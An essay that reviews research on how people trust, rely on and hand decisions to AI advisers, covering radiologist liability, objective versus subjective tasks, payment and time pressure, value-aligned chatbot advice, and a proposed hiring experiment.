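Jurors were more willing to excuse a radiologist for agreeing with an AI's wrong answer when they knew the AI made mistakes. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the jurors sided with the patient when the AI and the radiologist had both missed a bleed. Only a third did when they had also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

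A simplified calculation shows how this incentive can change a decision while trust stays the same. Suppose an AI flags a scan, and the radiologist thinks there is a probability *p* that the patient really is bleeding. Reporting a bleed that isn't there costs 1 unit in needless tests. Missing a real one costs *L* units, including the harm to the patient and any lawsuit. Reporting the bleed is the cheaper choice when

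*pL* > 1 − *p*

that is, when *p* is above 1/(1 + *L*). Imagine that a missed bleed costs 9 units if nobody will ever learn of the AI's warning, but 19 if a jury will see it. The radiologist should then report a bleed at any probability above 10% in the first case and above 5% in the second. A radiologist who puts the probability at 7% would dismiss the warning in private and follow it when it goes on record, with the same low opinion of the AI both times.

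The extra caution might sometimes help patients, since a few of those dismissed warnings would be right. But radiologists would also report bleeds they don't believe are there. Hospitals can reduce the pressure by changing how radiologists work. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up experiment in which the AI flagged a scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, 75% of jurors found them at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

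Verdicts like these measure the incentive but don't show that radiologists respond to it. Penn State mentions research in which AI led doctors to change their minds about treatment, but the doctors may just have found its advice convincing. To tell these reasons apart, researchers could give radiologists the same flagged scans and vary only whether the AI's opinion goes into the patient's record. Radiologists who follow the AI because they trust it should follow it equally often in both conditions.

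## When the task is presented as a test of performance

Most experiments on whether people follow a machine's advice are set up as tests. Participants name the larger country, solve a puzzle or recall a detail from a film, and the researchers mark the answers. Outside the laboratory, people also ask chatbots whether to change jobs or forgive a friend, and nobody marks what they decide. If people rely on machines differently when they think they are being tested, these experiments will be a poor guide to how they use AI elsewhere.

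Presenting a task as a test of performance can mean at least three things. Suppose a recruiter has a program that recommends which applicant to hire for a sales job. The recruiter's manager might say any of the following:

- *There is a right answer.* One applicant will sell more than the others, and the task is to pick that person.
- *Success counts.* The recruiter earns a bonus for every good hire, and the manager will review the results.
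- *Only the program's results matter.* The recruiter should look at how well its past recommendations turned out, and ignore how it works and whose interests it serves.

A task can be scored without having right answers, as in a debating contest, or have right answers without being scored, as in a crossword. The table gives predictions rather than findings about how each message affects a person using a machine, based on what the definitions of trust, attribution and offloading suggest.

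| What people hear | Trust | Attribution | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a right answer | Performance trust rises | Intelligence matters more than intentions | People hand over more work |
| Success counts | Trust has more influence on what people do | Little change | People keep the work if effort improves the answer, and shift blame if others are watching |
| Only results matter | Performance trust follows the machine's record, and moral trust matters little | Intentions stop mattering | Work goes to whoever has the better record |

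When a task has a right answer, people should be more willing to follow a machine's advice, because they associate machines with facts and calculation. If they can earn a bonus, they also have something to lose, which Mayer and colleagues consider necessary for trust. Their opinion of the machine should therefore affect their choices more than when nothing is at stake. If only results matter, people should not care whether the machine means well.

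### Tasks with a right answer

Much of the evidence that people prefer machines for factual tasks and humans for personal ones dates from before ChatGPT. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarised their six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People relied on algorithms more for tasks that seemed objective (based on measurable facts) than for subjective ones (based on opinion or intuition). In one experiment, about 2% of people clicked on an advert for dating advice when the adviser was human, and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were about the same.

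Castelo and colleagues also found that they could make a task seem more objective. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, describes an algorithm's dating advert that drew more clicks when it claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. However, a click shows curiosity more than reliance, and the claim also praised the algorithm's method.

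A further experiment, on predicting the future value of a stock index, helps to explain the effect. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Castelo and colleagues also told some participants in each group that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. People relied on the algorithm least when they had read that feelings drive prices and had not heard about these abilities. Their reliance score averaged 0.22, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 in the other three groups.

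This experiment varied which abilities a forecaster seemed to need. The question always had a right answer, since a stock index will have a definite future value whatever drives it. People who thought algorithms could understand emotion no longer minded using one for a task that seemed to require that ability. They apparently judged whether the machine had the right abilities for the job, and people usually assume it does when the task has a right answer.

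*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence for this, because all its tasks had right answers. The researchers recruited over 1,100 people across several experiments. In the main ones, participants judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described in census data earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered by moving a slider between two options, then saw advice and could move the slider again.

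The advice was based on the average answer of about 50 people who had done the task earlier. Some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from humans, but both groups got the same advice and read that its source was 80% accurate. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task.

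| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Gain in accuracy from "human" advice | Gain in accuracy from "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period | AI (67%) | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| City | AI (62%) | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Income | AI (66%) | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Sarcasm | Humans (80%) | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

People changed their answers more often after advice labelled as AI in the first three tasks, and more often after advice labelled as human in the sarcasm task. The sarcasm advice was wrong on more questions than the advice in the other tasks, which is probably why using it more often did not improve accuracy. People who changed their answers moved about as far towards the advice under either label. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much weight to give it, and that the label affects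 only the first decision. They found similar results with dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

The sarcasm question had a right answer in this experiment, just as the income question did, yet people preferred human advice on sarcasm. So a right answer is not enough to make people favour a machine. People preferred the adviser they thought would do better, but the experiment measured these opinions without changing them, so something else may have shaped both the opinion and the preference. The opinions are also several years old, and people who have since joked with a chatbot may rate AI higher on sarcasm.

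Opinions about a type of task seem harder to change with a general description of AI. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read a history of AI, an overview of its performance on language and reasoning tasks, or a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then imagined using AI for insurance, health care and personal relationships. In each area, one version of the system made recommendations and another generated content.

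The texts made almost no difference to people's willingness to follow the AI, which averaged 4.51 on a seven-point scale after the text about its performance, 4.25 after the history and 4.30 after the recipe. None of these differences was statistically reliable. Readers also found the text about performance the hardest to understand. They trusted AI most for insurance, less for health care and least for relationships, as Castelo's research would predict. But insurance and relationships differ in many ways besides whether their questions have right answers, such as how private the information is. Overall, people trusted recommendation systems more than generative ones, although Guidi and colleagues had expected the opposite because of the excitement around generative systems.

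Other recent studies fit the older pattern less well. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. People may find it easier to accept an algorithm when they can read its answer before judging it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people received advice from a language model on 30 decisions. The advice made their decisions less polarised, and this effect did not differ significantly between objective and subjective decisions.

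People are usually more willing to rely on a machine for facts than for sympathy, but *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found the reverse when it asked people how comfortable they were relying on a chatbot for health information instead of searching for it. Of the five types of task, they consistently preferred the chatbot only for emotional companionship, and they favoured it least for answering medical questions. This is probably because the alternative was a search engine, which is good at finding facts but offers no company, and not a person. Whether people turn to a machine for facts or for sympathy therefore depends partly on what else they could use.

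People also increasingly ask chatbots questions that have no right answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people treat a chatbot as an authority on personal matters, for example by asking whether a relationship is right for them. They excluded requests for information that users could weigh for themselves. Treating a chatbot as an authority became more common between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public collections. The trend was similar in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who tended to underestimate how often they did it.

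These results show that people will hand over a task even when it has no right answer. They do not show that people now trust machines more with personal questions than with factual ones, because Cheng and colleagues left factual questions out of their categories. People may ask a chatbot to save effort, since asking takes one typed sentence, or to share the burden of deciding, which is partly why they have long consulted oracles. They can do either without much confidence that the answer is correct. In an experiment Cheng and colleagues ran with 520 people, those with warmer and more positive views of AI were more likely to use it in this way.

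### Scoring and paying for success

In the third of their studies with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of rewards and feedback. They recruited 450 people online and randomly assigned 238 of them to receive 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery. These 238 also learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 received neither the rewards nor the feedback. As in the second study, everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

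| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle they did alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, without making them less likely to accept good advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that people surrender less when they have a reason to check and can learn from their mistakes. Even with payment and feedback, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer in 57.7% of cases.

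The last row shows that people also improved at solving puzzles alone, by about the same amount (22 points). This makes it less certain that they became warier of the chatbot, because people who can solve a puzzle are better able to reject a wrong answer to it.

If the last row shows how many puzzles people would have solved unaided, repeating the rough calculation for the first study separates the two effects. Without payment and feedback, people would have solved about 42 out of 100 unaided, but they rejected the chatbot's wrong answer on only 20, so they lost at least 22 correct answers by following it. With payment and feedback, they would have solved about 64 unaided, but they rejected the wrong answer on 42, so they again lost at least 22. The chatbot misled people about as often as before, but on a smaller share of the puzzles they could have solved (about a third, down from a half).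 Much of the improvement therefore probably came from people trying harder or learning how the puzzles worked, and some from depending less on the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so it is unclear which caused the change. Payment should mainly affect people who were saving effort, while feedback should mainly affect those who trusted the chatbot. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group payment, one feedback, one both and one neither.

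Earlier studies of other tasks are only partly helpful. Payment alone reduced unnecessary reminders in Gilbert's memory game. Displaying the score changed nothing in Trierweiler's tracking task, but the program there made no errors for the score to reveal. Shaw and Nave's participants had few chances to learn how reliable the chatbot was. Each person did about seven puzzles, one of them without the chatbot, and roughly half the chatbot's answers were right. Someone who kept following it after seeing it fail two or three times may still have had good reason to trust it.

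Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the payment and gave no feedback after two practice questions. They recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The AI was right on half of the reviews. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three arrangements:

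- a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer
- the same bonus, but with a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer
- a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer given within 30 seconds

Haduong and Smith assumed that the threat of losing money would make people use the advice more wisely. People took 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not become clearly more accurate, and they got slightly worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI disagreed. This measure fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation of the advice and by 8% among those who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. It stayed the same among people who saw the AI's key words highlighted in the review.

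The penalty probably failed because thinking longer about these reviews does not help much. In earlier research, people identified fake reviews only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. If *p* is a person's chance of being right, the expected payments for each review are:

bonus only: 0.50*p*

bonus and penalty: 0.50*p* − 0.80(1 − *p*) = 1.30*p* − 0.80

With the penalty, each improvement in accuracy is worth 2.6 times as much, so people have a strong reason to try harder. But they need to be right more than 61.5% of the time to gain anything, and someone who is right 55% of the time would expect to lose about 8 cents on each review. The penalty therefore rewarded a skill that most participants did not have. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, effort or practice raised the share of correct answers by half. Scoring can reduce people's reliance on a machine's errors when they can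 find the right answer themselves, but may only make them anxious when they can't.

This comparison is imperfect because the two experiments also differed in whether people received feedback, and because Haduong and Smith had no group without a bonus. Their study therefore shows only what an extra penalty does to people already working for money. They also guaranteed participants $20 an hour, which would have softened the penalty for anyone who took the guarantee into account.

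The deadline did more harm. When the advice came with an explanation from ChatGPT, people with a time limit used correct advice significantly less and followed wrong advice more often. They had 30 seconds per review but took 20 on average, compared with 30 under the other arrangements. One participant admitted to going along with the AI on the timed reviews. So a test that rewards speed can lead people to leave thinking to the machine even when they have time to do it themselves.

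Haduong and Smith also asked how much people trusted the AI adviser. People who reported more trust were less likely to correct their mistakes by following good advice and more likely to keep their right answers when the advice was bad, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They measured trust after the task, and the result is hard to explain, but it does not support the prediction that trust has more influence on behaviour when money is at stake.

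Scoring can also encourage people to hand a task over to a machine when they are rewarded for a different one. Wahn and Schmitz's students could earn money from puzzles only by leaving all the tracking to the program, and they left most of it. A recruiter might read every application carefully if given a bonus for good hires, but accept whatever the program recommends if the bonus is for the number of vacancies filled.

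No manager or colleague watched the participants in any of these experiments, so the results do not show whether being watched makes people use a machine to share the blame. Haduong and Smith cite earlier research in which managers under pressure from responsibility used advice less appropriately, but those managers described how they would behave and were not observed. People earning money in private have little reason to want an excuse, but they would have more if they had to explain a bad hire to a manager.

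### Judging a machine only by its results

People don't seem to judge machines only by results. Vodrahalli's participants read that the AI and the human adviser were both 80% accurate, but still preferred whichever they believed to be better at the task. They did not see the adviser's results during the experiment, and may have doubted the figure. Castelo and colleagues found that evidence of an algorithm outperforming humans was less convincing when the task seemed subjective. Someone who doesn't think romantic compatibility can be measured has no reason to be impressed by a dating algorithm's success rate.

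How much performance matters for trust also depends on the machine. Everett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five types of AI studied, but more strongly for general algorithms and self-driving vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. Similarly, performance was a better indicator of trust than morality for map software, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. In a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, people feared AI in an occupation more when the abilities they expected it to have did not match those they thought the job required.

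Map software is easy to judge by results because its users agree that a good result is arriving quickly at the right place, and they can see whether they did. A drone that always destroys its target performs very well by its operator's standards, but that gives no reason to trust it to a person who might be the target or who objects to the war. By Lee and See's definition, performance is a reason for trust only when the machine performs well at something the person wants. The correlations that Everett and colleagues cite cannot prove this explanation, because they come from ratings and not from experiments that change a machine's goals while keeping its abilities the same.

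One part of Hüholt's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), compared how people use ChatGPT for tasks that seem typical of humans and tasks that seem typical of computers. It combined three experiments with 624 participants and an analysis of 5,394 ChatGPT prompts. When ChatGPT did human-like tasks, people credited it with more of a mind but trusted it less.

Attributing a mind to a machine does not always go with more trust. It did in Mao's study of Reddit users, where people who saw an assistant as more like a person also had more trust in its benevolence. But Mao compared different people's opinions of the same kind of assistant, while Hüholt changed the task. A human-like task may have made people think about minds and also raised their standards. Comforting someone requires warmth, and people wanted more of it from chatbots on human-like tasks. ChatGPT did adjust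 its style to the task, but not in the way users preferred. People in Hüholt's study may therefore have lost trust because the chatbot didn't offer what the task needed, not because they disliked machines with minds.

Some tasks produce no results by which to judge an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. They first had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values. Suppose it showed that a person valued caring for others more than achievement. The researchers then assumed that this person's values favoured the party, and presented three chatbots:

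| Chatbot | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision, same values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Same decision, other values | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Other decision, same values | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself | 40% |

Across eight dilemmas, people most often said they would ask the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what they had decided. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers to show them an alternative argued from values they accept. This would be very different from a test, where a wrong conclusion is just a mistake.

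However, the result does not show that people chose an adviser for its reasons. Two chatbots recommended the decision that a person's values favoured, and only one recommended the other. If participants had ignored the reasons and wanted the decision their values favoured 60% of the time, they would have split those choices between the first two chatbots, giving each about 30%, and the third would have received the remaining 40%. The actual shares were almost exactly these. Park and colleagues inferred the "favoured" decision from the questionnaire and did not ask people what they would do, so some participants may have already agreed with the third chatbot. The best test of reasons is to compare the two chatbots that recommended the same decision, and people chose them about equally often (*p* = 0.54). The researchers could have tested whether people want shared values by adding a fourth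 chatbot that recommended the other decision for the other reason.

Park and colleagues then asked people to choose one of the same three chatbots, or none, for new tasks such as responding to an apology or shortlisting job candidates. People no longer preferred the chatbot that had disagreed with them. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the chatbot, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. They refused in 27% of cases when it would draft a message for them to check, though those tasks were different.

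This increase fits Mayer's definition of trust, because letting a chatbot act means accepting the consequences of what it does, whereas a person who only consults it can ignore a bad suggestion. It also shows that people can prefer one adviser to another without trusting it with a decision. The choices were hypothetical, and people had no record of successes or failures for any of the chatbots. Those with the strongest value preferences were more likely to refuse help with advice and drafting. This suggests that some people refused because the decision was important to them, not because they thought a chatbot would do it badly, so a good record might not change their minds.

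### Measuring trust, attribution and offloading together

No experiment seems to have presented the same task in these different ways and measured trust, attribution and offloading together. The nearest is another part of Hüholt's dissertation, which studied a donation decision in two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants could make the decision themselves or delegate it, in some cases to an AI and in others to another human. More people delegated when they could delegate to an AI. Those who delegated felt less responsible, and the reduction was larger with an AI.

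Hüholt also asked participants how capable they thought the AI was. When the decision had real consequences, people adjusted this opinion in a self-serving way that could justify handing the decision over. This result contradicts the prediction that raising the stakes would make little difference to attribution. It also complicates the usual explanation that people delegate to an AI because they think it capable, since some may think it capable because they want to delegate.

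Researchers could use the recruiter's task to separate these explanations. They could give every participant the same applicants and the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and vary three things independently. They could tell participants either that sales figures will show who was the best hire or that the choice is a matter of judgement. They could pay either a fixed fee or a bonus for good hires. After showing everyone the program's record, they could also tell some participants that its maker earns a commission on certain applicants.

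The researchers would have to measure more than whom the participants hired. They could record whether participants opened the applicants' files, to see how much of the work they had handed to the program. They could ask separately about the program's ability, its honesty and whose side it was on, and about how responsible participants felt for a bad hire. As Colombatto and colleagues did, they could ask half the participants some of these questions before the task and the other half afterwards, to see whether people change their opinion of the program to suit what they have done.

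If a bonus made recruiters open more files but didn't change their trust in the program, they had probably been saving effort. If the promise of sales figures made them follow the program more and rate its ability higher, even before using it, that would point to attributed intelligence and performance trust. If learning of the commission made them reject recommendations from a program with an excellent record, they cared about more than its results.
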